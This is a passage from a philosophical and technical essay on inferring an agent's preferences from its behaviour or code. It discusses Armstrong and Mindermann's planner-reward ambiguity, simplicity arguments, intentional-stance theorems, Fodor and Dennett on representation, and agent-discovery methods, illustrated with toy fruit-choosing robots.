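Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers reward functions from behaviour, already knew of milder ambiguities. One is that the zero point and unit of a reward scale are arbitrary. Another arises when an agent has faced too few situations. If a rational robot has never seen a banana, an onlooker can't tell from its choices how much it likes bananas, but can find out by offering it some. The onlooker in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof has nothing left to observe, so they can't resolve the ambiguity this way.

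Using probabilities doesn't avoid the problem either. To calculate how likely some behaviour is if the agent has reward function *R*, an onlooker must take a weighted average over the planners the agent might have. Those weights amount to a view of human error, which the onlooker was supposed to do without.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without extra assumptions. The comparison is a little misleading, because a realist thinks that what the robot wants is an "is", a fact about the robot that its behaviour doesn't reveal. Hume's point applies only when somebody uses the reward function as a standard for what ought to be done, for example by building a machine to maximise it. The theorem is about evidence, and it is compatible with there being a right answer about what the robot wants.

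### The cost of guessing wrong

An onlooker who only wants to predict the robot doesn't need to choose between the compatible pairs, since they all give the same predictions. But the choice matters to someone who wants to help the robot get what it wants.

The *regret* of a policy under a reward function is the gap between the best expected return that any policy could achieve and the return that this policy achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on it from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy π a helper follows,

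max over *R* of Reg(π, *R*) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and *R* of Reg(π′, *R*)).

In words, some reward function makes the helper's policy at least half as bad as the worst mistake possible in that environment.

To see why, let *M* be the largest possible regret, and let π′ be a policy that has this regret under some reward function *R*′. The best policy for *R*′ therefore scores *M* more than π′. The helper's policy either has a regret of at least *M*/2 under *R*′ or scores more than *M*/2 above π′. In the second case, reversing the sign of *R*′ makes the helper's policy score more than *M*/2 below π′, so its regret under the reversed function exceeds *M*/2.

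For example, suppose a helper must give a robot either an apple or a banana, and the rewards lie between −1 and 1. The worst mistake is to give a fruit worth −1 when the other is worth 1, which is a regret of 2. A helper who always gives apples risks that mistake. A helper who tosses a coin gets 0 on average in the same situation, so the expected regret is 1, half the maximum, and this is the lowest worst-case regret that hedging can achieve.

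The bound describes the worst case among all reward functions, but it is not evidence that the worst case is likely. It applies here because the policy rules out none of them. An onlooker who could rule out even just the hatred of apples would face a smaller risk.

### Five descriptions of one robot

Most of the planners the theorem allows are too odd to consider individually. Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three "degenerate" planner-reward pairs that are easy to build from any policy.

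In the first pair, the reward is zero for everything and an *indifferent* planner simply returns the policy. The second gives a reward of 1 for whatever action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other, and its *greedy* planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The third gives the prescribed action −1 instead of 1, and its *anti-greedy* planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

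The table below gives these for the table robot, along with the ranking of apple, banana and cherry (scored 1, 0 and −1) and the same ranking with its sign reversed. Each cell gives the reward for the fruit the robot takes, then the reward for the fruit it leaves.

| Pair | Apple or banana | Banana or cherry | Apple or cherry | What the planner does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking | 1, 0 | 0, −1 | 1, −1 | Takes the higher reward |
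| Reversed ranking | −1, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, 1 | Takes the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Follows the table |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Takes the higher reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Takes the lower reward |

All five pairs produce the same choices, but a helper would do something different for each. A helper who believed the ranking would provide apples, and one who believed the reversed ranking would provide cherries. The indifferent robot needs no help, because nothing matters to it. The greedy robot doesn't care about fruit itself. It values a banana at 1 when offered with a cherry and at 0 when offered with an apple, because it only wants to do what its table lists, and it already does that perfectly. The anti-greedy robot wants the opposite and fails every time, so a helper who believed in this pair would try to stop it from following its table.

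The greedy pair also fits the robot whose table forms a cycle, though no ranking of fruit could. A reward function in this framework can depend on the whole situation, including what else is on the counter. This lets us describe any agent as perfectly rational, but with a reward function that only repeats what the agent does.

### Why short descriptions do not settle it

When many hypotheses fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this would work for planners and rewards. They measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing.

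The argument starts from the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits the policy. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, and a few more lines of code then produce the indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy pair from it. The greedy planner, for example, needs only a loop that compares each reward with the best so far. So each of these degenerate pairs is at most slightly longer than the simplest pair. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code, so any pair has a reversed version of almost the same length.

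How much "slightly" amounts to depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the pair that most people would consider correct, while every other pair needs a very long program. Because there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c*-reasonable if the conversions just described add at most *c* to the length of the shortest program. They prove that in such a language, the three degenerate pairs are within *c* of the minimum length, and a pair and its reversed twin are within *c* of each other.

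The paper's claims are not equally well supported. Armstrong and Mindermann fully prove that any reward function fits some planner. They first state the two claims about simplicity in a form they call "semi-formal", because it refers to a "reasonable" language, and then as propositions whose proofs assume a *c*-reasonable one. Their main result, which they label an informal theorem, also claims that the degenerate pairs are simpler than the reasonable pair, meaning the one that matches human judgements of how rational the agent is. They do not prove this, but state it as a conjecture and call the arguments for it "mostly qualitative".

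One of these arguments is about how much detail a reasonable pair must contain. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. As well as including an anchoring bias, the pair must give the size of the effect for each person and product, and account for the effect apparently being stronger for chocolate than for wine.

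People also disagree about what is reasonable. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices were rational in Allais's gambles, the answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even the order of the questions can affect how people assess their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a decomposition of somebody's policy would also carry information about the personality, history and "the cultural background of the decomposer".

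Onlookers may disagree about what a person wants, but that alone is weak evidence that part of any answer is about the onlooker who gives it. Doctors from different traditions also disagree about the same patient, and some of them are wrong about the disease. To prove that the onlooker supplies part of the answer, one would need to show that no fact about the agent could settle the disagreement.

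### Could the sensible description be the shortest?

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo objected to the unproved step. He accepted that the degenerate pairs are nearly as short as the simplest pair, but pointed out that the simplest pair might be the sensible one, which he called the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. If so, a search that examines pairs from shortest to longest would find the sensible pair first and stop.

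A bigger table robot that chooses among 20 fruits can face 190 possible offers, so its table needs 190 entries with two possible winners each, or 190 bits. If the table follows a ranking, however, about 61 bits specify the ranking, and a short rule gives all the entries. The shortest program that prints the table will therefore probably contain the ranking. The greedy pair needs the table in its reward function, and the shortest way to write the table already includes the ranking and the rule for using it, so the greedy pair is the ranking pair plus some extra code.

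Kokotajlo answered the qualitative arguments along the same lines. A reasonable pair for a human being would be complicated, but so is human behaviour, and all that matters is whether some other way of generating that behaviour is shorter. A pair may also contain information that the policy lacks and still not need a longer program. People have long failed to find a simple theory of human rationality, but physics is unfinished too, and few people take that as a reason not to look for simple laws.

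He thought the original argument would prove too much if it worked. Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and this split also has degenerate versions. The initial conditions could be an empty void, with a single law that everything in history happens as it did. That law predicts perfectly but is useless for answering "what if" questions. A physicist who relied on it would have to say that history would have gone the same way even if someone had put nuclear launch codes on the internet.

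Armstrong replied that physicists are mostly trying to predict, which corresponds to finding the policy, and simplicity works well for that. Splitting the policy into a planner and a reward function is a further step. Another commenter gave what seems the better reason for treating the cases differently. The laws of physics apply at every moment, so the history of the universe contains countless examples of one state leading to the next. An onlooker who watches one person sees only the result of applying one planner to one reward function, never the reward function itself. Watching many people would supply more examples only if the onlooker assumed they shared a planner.

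Armstrong conceded that the step about the degenerate pairs has much stronger formal support than the step about the complexity of the sensible pair. He didn't consider the three degenerate pairs a serious threat, because two bits of information would exclude them. But slightly less degenerate pairs would then take their place, and an onlooker who excluded all of those would have more or less specified the right pair by hand.

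He thought the sensible pair seems simple only because people can't switch off their theory of mind. When people see someone slam a door, they effortlessly judge that he's angry, but that doesn't make the judgement easy to write as a program.

His main argument concerned what he called the *bias function*. Each pair has one, and it measures how far the agent falls short, in each situation, of what would be best by its own reward function. The shortfall is always zero for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and 1 at every step for the anti-greedy pair. For a sensible description of a human being, it varies in complicated ways. It might be large when the person sets a price after writing down an arbitrary number, and small when the person picks the cheaper of two identical tins.

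A program for the sensible pair therefore determines both the policy and a complicated bias function, so it must be at least about as long as the shortest program that produces both. Armstrong compared this to compressed files. A file that unpacks into two largely unrelated pictures has to be bigger than one that unpacks into only the first.

Kokotajlo replied that this argument is circular. If the sensible pair is the shortest way to generate the policy, then the second picture is related to the first and adds no complexity. Armstrong accepted that there might be a simple way to get the bias function from the policy, but he thought the claim needed support and that the failure to find one so far was evidence against it.

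Part of the exchange was about which facts count. Kokotajlo observed that one can read extra facts off almost any description. For example, "20 digits of 9s" is a shorter way to write a long row of nines, and it also shows how to spell "digits", but the spelling doesn't make the number more complex. Armstrong answered that finding such differences requires looking inside the algorithm, which he was not doing. He was only treating the planner and the reward function as two pieces and combining them.

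This answers the example about spelling well, because the bias function stays the same however someone writes the two pieces down. But the argument leaves out what is inside the person, which is an obvious place to look because Kokotajlo's hypothesis is about what generates a person's behaviour. If brains produced behaviour by applying something like a planner to something like a reward function, the sensible pair might well be close to the shortest description. One commenter said he would be astonished if brains worked this way. Kokotajlo suspected the hypothesis was false. He expected a better science of the mind to find many components that don't automatically divide into two, and he thought people would then argue about which components to call the reward.

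Kokotajlo's objection shows that nobody has established that the degenerate pairs are simpler for human beings. Nobody has established that the sensible pair is simpler either, and one of his own examples suggests how hard it would be to tell. In it, a man says he wants to help the poor but gives little, gives publicly and gives to ineffective charities. One explanation is that he wants to help but has a separate failing behind each of these facts. A shorter one is that he wants other people to think he cares. Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether we should accept the shorter explanation as true. Many people would, though some who know the man well might not.

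### The reversed twin

The bias function doesn't help with sign reversal. In the 20-fruit case, a program for the reversed ranking has "lower" where the original has "higher", so it is no longer than the original. The same is true for any agent, however orderly. So even if Kokotajlo's hypothesis were correct, another pair of about the same length as the sensible one would assign the agent exactly the opposite preferences.

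Kokotajlo suggested that the same trick works in any science, because inverting a theory's parts so that the changes cancel out produces a theory nearly as short as the original. Armstrong concluded instead that preferences must be a special case, since Occam's razor works elsewhere.

Both views seem partly right. Physicists could swap "positive" and "negative" charge throughout their textbooks without changing any prediction. Nobody worries about this, because nobody needs to know which charge is *really* positive. But the sign of a preference is often what the onlooker wants to know, in order to choose whether to bring the robot apples or cherries. An instrumentalist can still treat the sign as a convention, but a realist needs something in the robot to determine it.

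One natural suggestion is to ask the agent. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued that an onlooker should try to fit all the evidence, including what people say about themselves, such as that they would be exercising instead of watching television if they were more rational. Remarks like this seem to be about the split between what a person wants and how rationally they pursue it, and they seem to contradict a description on which the speaker wants nothing.

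Armstrong's answer was that speaking is one more kind of behaviour. If the table robot had a loudspeaker that announced "I like apples", an onlooker who favours the reversed ranking could say that the robot picks the least true sentence, just as it picks the fruit it likes least. To use the announcement as evidence, the onlooker has to assume that the robot usually tells the truth, or at least tries to. That assumption is normally very reasonable for people, but the onlooker can't infer it from the policy.

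In the same discussion, Armstrong said that treating an agent as a planner and a reward function is basically taking the intentional stance, which people do either to predict the agent or to learn its preferences and satisfy them. He concluded that the split "is not a natural fact about the world". That claim is stronger than his position a year later, when he allowed that preferences might be a natural abstraction, and stronger than the theorems imply. They show that behaviour and simplicity don't pick out a single planner-reward pair, but they don't rule out that something else could.

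### Moving the labels inside the box

In 2020, Armstrong argued that an onlooker who examines the agent's internal workings faces a similar problem, even if they can read every line of its code.

As mentioned in the first section, someone could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" in a diagram of an agent without changing the arrows. The same swap is possible for the score robot without changing its code. So far we have treated the robot's stored numbers as its preferences, but they could equally be estimates of how much sugar each fruit contains. In that case the numbers are beliefs, and the preference for sugar lies in the step that picks the higher number.

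The onlooker can also move the boundaries of the boxes. They could draw the "preferences" box around only the wire that carries information from the sensors, do the same for "beliefs", and expand the "action selector" to contain the rest of the robot. The first two boxes then only pass their input along, but every arrow is still in place. Armstrong notes that this is almost exactly the indifferent planner again. If the onlooker instead expands "preferences" to include nearly everything and shrinks the action selector to a small part, the result resembles the greedy or the anti-greedy planner.

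Armstrong thinks simplicity makes matters worse, because a description with conduits doesn't need to specify the real boundaries between beliefs, preferences and selection. A commenter disagreed, arguing that dividing a program into modules often makes it much shorter. Programmers can write a piece of code once and use it in many places, and specifying where the modules begin and end adds very little length.

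This is a good point about programs, and Armstrong didn't dispute it. He replied that the division that makes the code shortest probably won't separate preferences from everything else. To save space, for example, a programmer might use one list-sorting module both to rank fruit and to decide which memories to delete. The onlooker would learn a lot about the robot by finding this module but still wouldn't know whether to call it a preference.

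An onlooker who has the code can rule out some explanations. If the onlooker can see that the table robot contains a table and no scores, an explanation in which the robot compares scores is false as an account of its mechanism, though it still predicts the robot's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems are about policies, so they don't apply directly to an onlooker who requires explanations to match the code. Without their support, the relabelling argument is weaker. It shows that the shape of a diagram doesn't determine the labels, but an onlooker with the code knows much more than the shape, including what each part responds to and what happens when someone changes it.

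### A goal for every machine

Armstrong and Mindermann hold the environment fixed and let the planner be as foolish as it must be to fit the agent's actions. McGregor and colleagues instead assume that the agent is perfectly rational and let it be as wrong as necessary about its surroundings. The table robot can love cherries on either approach, if it is incompetent on the first or misinformed on the second. A misinformed robot might believe, when faced with a single offer, that the attendant will swap whatever it takes, and that an apple is the most likely to get it a cherry in exchange and a cherry the least likely.

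The onlooker attributes to the agent an imaginary environment in which the agent's policy has the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. Such an environment is a *reading* of the agent. It represents the agent's supposed beliefs and goal together, and the two are hard to separate. The agent never observes whether it has succeeded.

An observer can interpret any system as following the best available policy, for example by assuming an environment in which success never happens. Every policy then has zero probability of success, so all of them are equally good, including that of a robot that chooses fruit at random. Such an interpretation explains nothing, because it would fit any other behaviour equally well.

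A more demanding onlooker could therefore ask for a reading on which the agent's policy is the *only* best one, so that the goal and beliefs are enough to predict what the agent will do. A system has such a reading if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove this in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, by building an environment that tests whether the agent sticks to its policy.

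At each step of the table robot's test, the environment presents a random offer and has a 0.75 chance of signalling success. If the robot ever departs from its table, the environment changes permanently into one where success is impossible, which McGregor and colleagues call the doom environment. A robot that always follows the table keeps getting chances, so the probability that it never succeeds shrinks to zero. A robot that departs on the first step gets only one chance, so it succeeds with probability 0.75. If it departs on the third step, it gets three chances, and the probability is 1 − 0.25³, or about 0.98. Any departure leaves some probability of failure, so always following the table is the only optimal policy.

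Two details of the test matter. It has to present every offer eventually, or the robot could respond to the missing ones in any way. It must also never make success certain, because an agent that was sure it had already succeeded would have no reason to keep to its policy. The figure of 0.75 is arbitrary, and any probability strictly between 0 and 1 would work.

The other half of the theorem explains why random choice is an exception. The ticket robot tosses a coin to choose between a sure banana and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of an apple. At that point it is an even mixture of a robot that takes the banana and one that takes the gamble, so its probability of success is the average of theirs. One of them must do at least as well as the average, so the coin-tosser can never be the only best policy.

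Whether any preference makes an agent's policy the only best one can depend on which alternatives the onlooker thinks the agent had. In a version of the absent-minded driver problem, a driver with no memory wants to leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits. If she continues past each exit with probability *q*, she succeeds with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* is a half. Tossing a coin at each exit is the only best policy for a driver with no memory, and it succeeds a quarter of the time. A driver who could count would do better by ignoring the first exit and taking the second, so the wish to leave at the second exit singles out the coin-tosser's policy only if the onlooker excludes policies that require memory.

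McGregor and colleagues show that requiring the attributed beliefs to change sensibly as the agent learns more does not exclude any readings, even silly ones, as long as the onlooker compares the agent with all possible policies. If a reading is permissible at one step, the onlooker can always update it by a version of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, and the updated reading will be permissible at the next step.

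An agent whose goal is to succeed at least once must update as though it has not yet succeeded, even if it probably has. Suppose it succeeds at the first step with probability 0.9 but can't tell whether it did. If it succeeded, it needs action A to succeed again, but if it failed, it needs action B. Since a second success adds nothing, it should always choose B. An onlooker who didn't know the goal might conclude that the agent was certain it had failed. So even the way an agent's beliefs update depends on which goal the onlooker has attributed to it.

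These theorems make it hard to define agents by their behaviour alone. If every deterministic system perfectly pursues some goal, then doing so doesn't distinguish a person from a thermostat. McGregor and colleagues welcome the variety of interpretations, since they think an observer may choose whether to take the intentional stance and how to apply it. They contrast their result with the classical representation theorems, where the permitted utility functions differ only by fairly simple transformations, whereas their own interpretations of a single system can differ completely in character.

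The reading behind the proof is a bad one. It says the robot's goal is to do whatever it does, much as the greedy pair does, and an onlooker has to know the robot's whole policy before writing it down. The intentional stance is useful because a modest guess about what someone wants and believes predicts many things the onlooker hasn't yet seen. The framework can't yet rank readings by this standard. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the solution will come from bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited memory and computing power, but they say they have only begun to work on it. The framework might then rank a reading that credits the table robot with an elaborate theory of doom below one that the robot has enough memory to hold.

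## What would make a preference part of the agent's own algorithm?

The rival descriptions in the last section all fit what the robots do. Someone with a robot's code can also look for the place where a preference would be, and can change the code to see what happens. There are several ways to do this, and they lead to different conclusions about which robots have preferences.

### Calculated and deleted

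A program could calculate its preferences and immediately delete them, as a commenter on *Learning human preferences* pointed out, so computing preferences somewhere isn't enough to make them part of the agent's own algorithm.

Suppose a programmer changes the table robot's code so that, whenever an offer arrives, it counts how many entries each fruit wins, writes 2, 1 and 0 in spare memory, erases them, and then looks up the winner as usual. The ranking that used to exist only in the onlooker's notebook now exists briefly inside the robot at every offer. But if a fault wrote 0, 1 and 2 instead, the robot would take the same fruit, because it doesn't use the numbers to choose. That would still be true if it kept the numbers and showed them on a screen.

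One further change would make it do so. Suppose the robot counts the wins and then, without looking up the entry for the offer, takes the fruit with the higher count. Faced with a banana and a cherry, it compares 1 with 0 and takes the banana, so its policy is the same as before. But now a fault that wrote the counts as 0, 1 and 2 would make it take the cherry. The derivation *f*, which only the onlooker used to run, has become part of the robot's algorithm. Both versions of the robot count the wins in the same way, and they differ only in that this one uses the counts to choose.

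### Editing the robots

An observer can check whether a robot uses a stored value by changing it and watching the robot's choices. If the programmer raises the score robot's number for cherry from 1 to 4, the robot starts taking cherries over both apples and bananas. That one edit flips two choices and makes the new ranking cherry, apple, banana.

The table robot has no single entry that does this.

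| Edit | Choices that flip | What *f* returns, or the new score order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score robot: cherry from 1 to 4 | 2 | Cherry, apple, banana |
| Table robot: apple-and-banana entry to banana | 1 | Banana, apple, cherry |
| Table robot: banana-and-cherry entry to cherry | 1 | Apple, cherry, banana |
| Table robot: apple-and-cherry entry to cherry | 1 | No ranking (a cycle) |
| Table robot: both cherry entries to cherry | 2 | Cherry, apple, banana |

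The programmer can make the table robot copy the score robot's new behaviour by changing two entries, but those entries aren't linked, and changing only the apple-and-cherry entry leaves a cycle in its choices. The score robot can't have a cycle. It is also easier to extend, since adding a plum with a score of 2.5 settles three new choices, while the table robot would need three new entries.

Six of the eight possible tables for three fruits are orderly, meaning that they give a ranking, but with 20 fruits only about one table in 6 × 10³⁸ is. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that relies on this kind of contrast. They compare how likely a policy is under two methods of choosing one. The first method picks a reward function at random and then a near-optimal policy for it, while the second picks a policy at random. If rewards depend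 only on which fruit the robot gets, a particular orderly table for three fruits has a probability of 1/6 by the first method and 1/8 by the second, a ratio of 1.33. A cyclic table has a ratio of 0. For an orderly table of 20 fruits, the ratio is about 6 × 10³⁸.

A ratio like that is overwhelming evidence that the table's order did not arise by chance. Perhaps a programmer filled in the table from a list of favourites. But Xu and Rivera's definition doesn't depend on what is inside the agent, so a table robot and a score robot with the same policy get the same ratio. The onlooker can infer from the ratio that a ranking was probably involved somewhere, but not whether the robot has it.

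The economist from the first section could reply that the robot uses its table entries to choose, so it has three pairwise preferences even if it has no ranking, and the edits support this. But each entry controls only one choice, so calling it a preference adds nothing to a description of what the robot does when offered that pair. The score for cherry is more useful because it affects two choices, and would affect 19 if there were 20 fruits.

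Editing a stored number doesn't settle what it stands for. If the scores are estimates of sugar content, as in the last section's relabelling, raising the cherry's estimate to 4 flips the same two choices. An onlooker could check what changes the numbers. If the robot lowers the banana's score whenever a sugar meter gives a low reading, the score behaves like a belief about sugar. That won't help with the reversed twin, though, which takes whatever it dislikes most. Raising its dislike of cherries to 4 also makes it take cherries.

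### What an entity does, is and wants

In a short 2017 post, *An algorithm with preferences*, Armstrong distinguished three things people may want to know about an entity. The first is what it *does*, meaning its outputs. The second is what it *is*, meaning its algorithm, which he writes as alH for an entity H. The third is what it *wants*, which is an interpretation of what it does, and possibly of what it is, in the form of a utility or reward function.

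He thought that work on value learning often hides the interpretation by beginning with a sentence like "H is a boundedly rational agent that maximises *u*". That amounts to writing the entity as alH(*u*), an algorithm with a special variable for its goal, and so it assumes which part of the entity is the goal.

His example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a machine tries to help a person whose values it doesn't know. A parameter θ represents those values, and the person knows θ and acts on it by running the program alH(θ). If people were like this, what they want would be an objective fact about the universe. Knowing alH(·), the program without its goal filled in, would help the machine work out θ, but knowing only the combined program alH(θ) would not, because nothing in it would distinguish θ from the rest of the program.

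Interpretation has to go in the other direction. The onlooker starts with a program that has no such variable and looks for a program with a slot, alH*ᵢ*(·), and a utility function *uᵢ* to put in it, such that

alH = alH*ᵢ*(*uᵢ*).

The subscript is there because more than one pair may work. This is the same problem as with the planner and reward function, except that it concerns the agent's algorithm instead of its policy.

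The equation only has to hold for the one utility function that the onlooker puts in the slot, whereas editing shows what the program does with other utility functions. The score robot will choose by any three different numbers the programmer stores, so part of it works as a slot. The indifferent planner makes the same choices whatever reward function goes in its slot. An onlooker can still describe the score robot as an indifferent planner, but only by counting the stored numbers as part of the planner.

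The programmer can also remove a slot without changing what the robot does. Suppose the programmer replaces the scores with three instructions: take the apple if there is one; otherwise take the banana if there is one; otherwise take the cherry. This *checklist robot* has the same policy as the others. Moving the cherry line to the top changes the same two choices as raising the cherry's score to 4 did, and no order of the lines can produce a cycle. So the robot uses a ranking that the onlooker can edit, but no number or symbol in its memory represents how much it likes anything. Dennett and the philosopher Jerry Fodor disagreed about whether something like this could count as a belief or a desire.

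### The queen that came out early

In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett reported a chess-program designer's complaint about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent who believed it could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet Dennett held that nothing in the program meant "I should get my queen out early", and that the habit emerged from processes that were about other things.

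Fodor's view leaves little room for such cases. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he held that to believe or want something is to stand in a certain relation to a mental representation of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (1998) explains this relation as the role the representation plays in the system's computations. The "belief box" and "desire box" are shorthand for two different roles and need not be places in the brain. Typically, perception produces the representations in the belief box, and reasoning then draws on them.

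Fodor's slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". He knew that people often talk as if beliefs and desires could cause behaviour without being explicitly represented, and Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, describes his response. People call many impure liquids water, but the H₂O in them explains why they quench thirst. Fodor likewise thought that a belief or desire explains behaviour only in the core cases, where an inner representation causes the behaviour. The remark about the queen would be a derivative case, useful for predicting the program's moves but not for explaining them.

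Fodor had a good reason to be strict. If fitting a description were enough for having a belief, the planets would believe Kepler's laws, because their motion fits those laws. Fodor could answer that no state of a planet both represents the laws and causes its motion. Similarly, the table robot's choices fit a ranking that plays no part in producing them.

Dennett's story leaves open what was happening inside the program, though, and this matters. Cummins (1986) describes several possibilities in *Inexplicit Information*. In one, which he considers boring, the program has a general rule for deploying its highest-rated piece, and while running it writes down the goal of deploying the queen. That goal would not appear in the source code, but the program would represent it whenever the rule fired.

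In another version, the programmer tries to keep the queen back by making the program consider low-rated pieces first. But the routine that evaluates moves was designed for later in the game and gives aggressive moves higher scores. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the low-rated pieces' moves score badly and the program turns to the queen much too soon. Alternatively, the program may have poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins says that in this case the goal of bringing out the queen is really the opponent's.

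He also considers a program that contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, then deploy the queen". He denies that even this program believes it should deploy its queen early. It executes the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. The program represents the positions of the pieces and can reason from them, but it can't use the rule as a premise or revise it in the light of evidence. If the rule is written on a disk, the system that runs the chess program reads it, and the chess program itself has no access to it.

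The designer's prediction would work well in all three cases, at least against good opponents, but the programs differ in what would remove the habit. Deleting the explicit instruction would remove it and perhaps change little else. Correcting the evaluation routine would also remove it, but would change much of the program's other play. If the habit comes from poor tactics, it might disappear against a weak opponent without any change to the code. It seems wrong to credit all three programs with the same desire just because they bring out the same piece.

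Chandler wants to allow desires without representations, and suggests that the chess program *tacitly* wants to get its queen out. Roughly, an organism tacitly wants an outcome if one of its traits has the function of bringing that outcome about and no inner state has the function of triggering that trait. His example is a fungus that forms a loop when a roundworm touches it and strangles the worm. We readily say that the fungus wants to kill the worm, though nothing in it represents killing. This account doesn't attribute desires to planets, because their orbits have no function.

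But Chandler's account doesn't fit the chess program as well as he thinks. He uses Cummins's case of the low-rated pieces, in which the programmer was trying to keep the queen back. Deploying the queen early is a side effect of that design, so by Chandler's own definition the program doesn't want to do it. His account also makes a desire depend on what a trait is for, which depends on how the system came about, so two robots with identical code could want different things.

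Fodor's account has trouble with the checklist robot. If the scores in the score robot represent how good each fruit is, he could perhaps allow that it wants apples, but he would have to deny that the checklist robot does. An optimising compiler, a program that rewrites code to make it run faster, might turn the score robot into the checklist robot, and it would be strange if that made the robot lose its preference.

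The programmer of the score robot could, however, add a routine that waits longer for better fruit, or one that refuses bad trades, and both could use the scores already in memory. The checklist robot would need separate instructions for each new task. Being able to reuse the scores in this way is close to Cummins's requirement that a belief be available as a premise in reasoning. Explicit storage seems to matter less for whether a robot has a ranking than for how many ways it can use that ranking.

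### If the actions had different effects

Suppose someone rewires the counter so that reaching for one fruit delivers the other. The table robot keeps reaching for apples and gets bananas and cherries. The score robot does the same, because it compares the fruits in front of it, not the ones it will receive. A person who liked apples would soon start reaching for the other fruit.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) base a definition on this difference in *Discovering Agents*. They propose that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. Neither fruit robot is an agent by this definition, even though the score robot has a ranking and uses it.

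Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If the experimenter then puts the cheese usually on the left, or makes the ice so bad that the mouse usually slips, the mouse will switch to choosing left, provided it can learn about the change, for example over many trials.

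Kenton and colleagues also test what the mouse values for its own sake. The experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means. In their model, getting the cheese has no further effects, so there is no similar link to break, and the mouse still responds to the cheese. That response disappears only if the mouse's choice no longer affects anything. Their algorithm therefore labels the cheese as the mouse's utility and the move as its decision.

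So the test identifies both an agent and something in the world that its choices track, and a description of the mouse as wanting cheese has to pass experiments that a merely convenient description might fail. But the test doesn't find a preference in the mouse's algorithm. A mechanical mouse could use a four-entry table to go right if the cheese is usually on the right and the ice is mild, left if exactly one of these is false, and right if both are false. It would adapt to these changes exactly as a hungry mouse would without ever storing or calculating how good cheese is, so an onlooker could still be the only one who does that.

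The result also depends on the experimenter's choice of variables and assumptions. If the variables included the mouse's position but not the cheese, the position would be the last variable in the chain, and the algorithm would label it as what the mouse values. A mouse that fled from cheese would respond to the same changes in the opposite direction, and the algorithm would draw the same diagram. To infer from the direction that the mouse likes cheese, an observer must also assume that agents maximise expected utility in every situation, as Kenton and colleagues do in proving their method correct. This is an assumption about the planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that nobody can infer such assumptions from a policy.

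Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whoever applies their test must also choose how much of a system's history to include. A thermostat alone isn't an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone converted the heater it controls into a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the conversion, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same goes for most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which would behave differently only if someone retrained them. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. The table robot also passes the test when taken together with a programmer who would rewrite its table after the rewiring, but then it is natural to say that it is the programmer who wants the robot to end up with apples.

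### Reading states as beliefs and goals

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start from a system's internal states and ignore how the system came about. They ask when a machine with internal states, inputs and outputs can be interpreted as solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, an agent can't see the true state of the world but receives clues about it, and earns rewards that depend on that state and on its actions.

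The interpreter supplies a POMDP and a map ψ that assigns to each internal state *m* a belief ψ(*m*), which gives a probability for every hidden state. For the interpretation to hold, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the new state's belief must be the one Bayes' rule gives by updating the old state's belief on that input. The machine's output ω(*m*) must also be the best action for its belief, that is, ω(*m*) = π\*(ψ(*m*)), where π\* is the optimal policy for the POMDP.

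In their worked example, the machine's state is a number *m* between 0 and 1, which the interpreter reads as the machine's degree of belief that the hidden state is 1 and not 2. Suppose *m* is 0 and the machine receives input 1. Its update formula moves *m* to 0.25. According to the interpretation, the machine was certain that the hidden state was 2, and it took an action after which both hidden states were equally likely. Input 1 has a probability of 0.2 in hidden state 1 and 0.6 in hidden state 2, so Bayes' rule gives

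(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25.

The interpretation passes at this step. If the formula had moved *m* to 0.4, that particular map would have failed. So what happens inside the machine limits which beliefs an observer can attribute to it.

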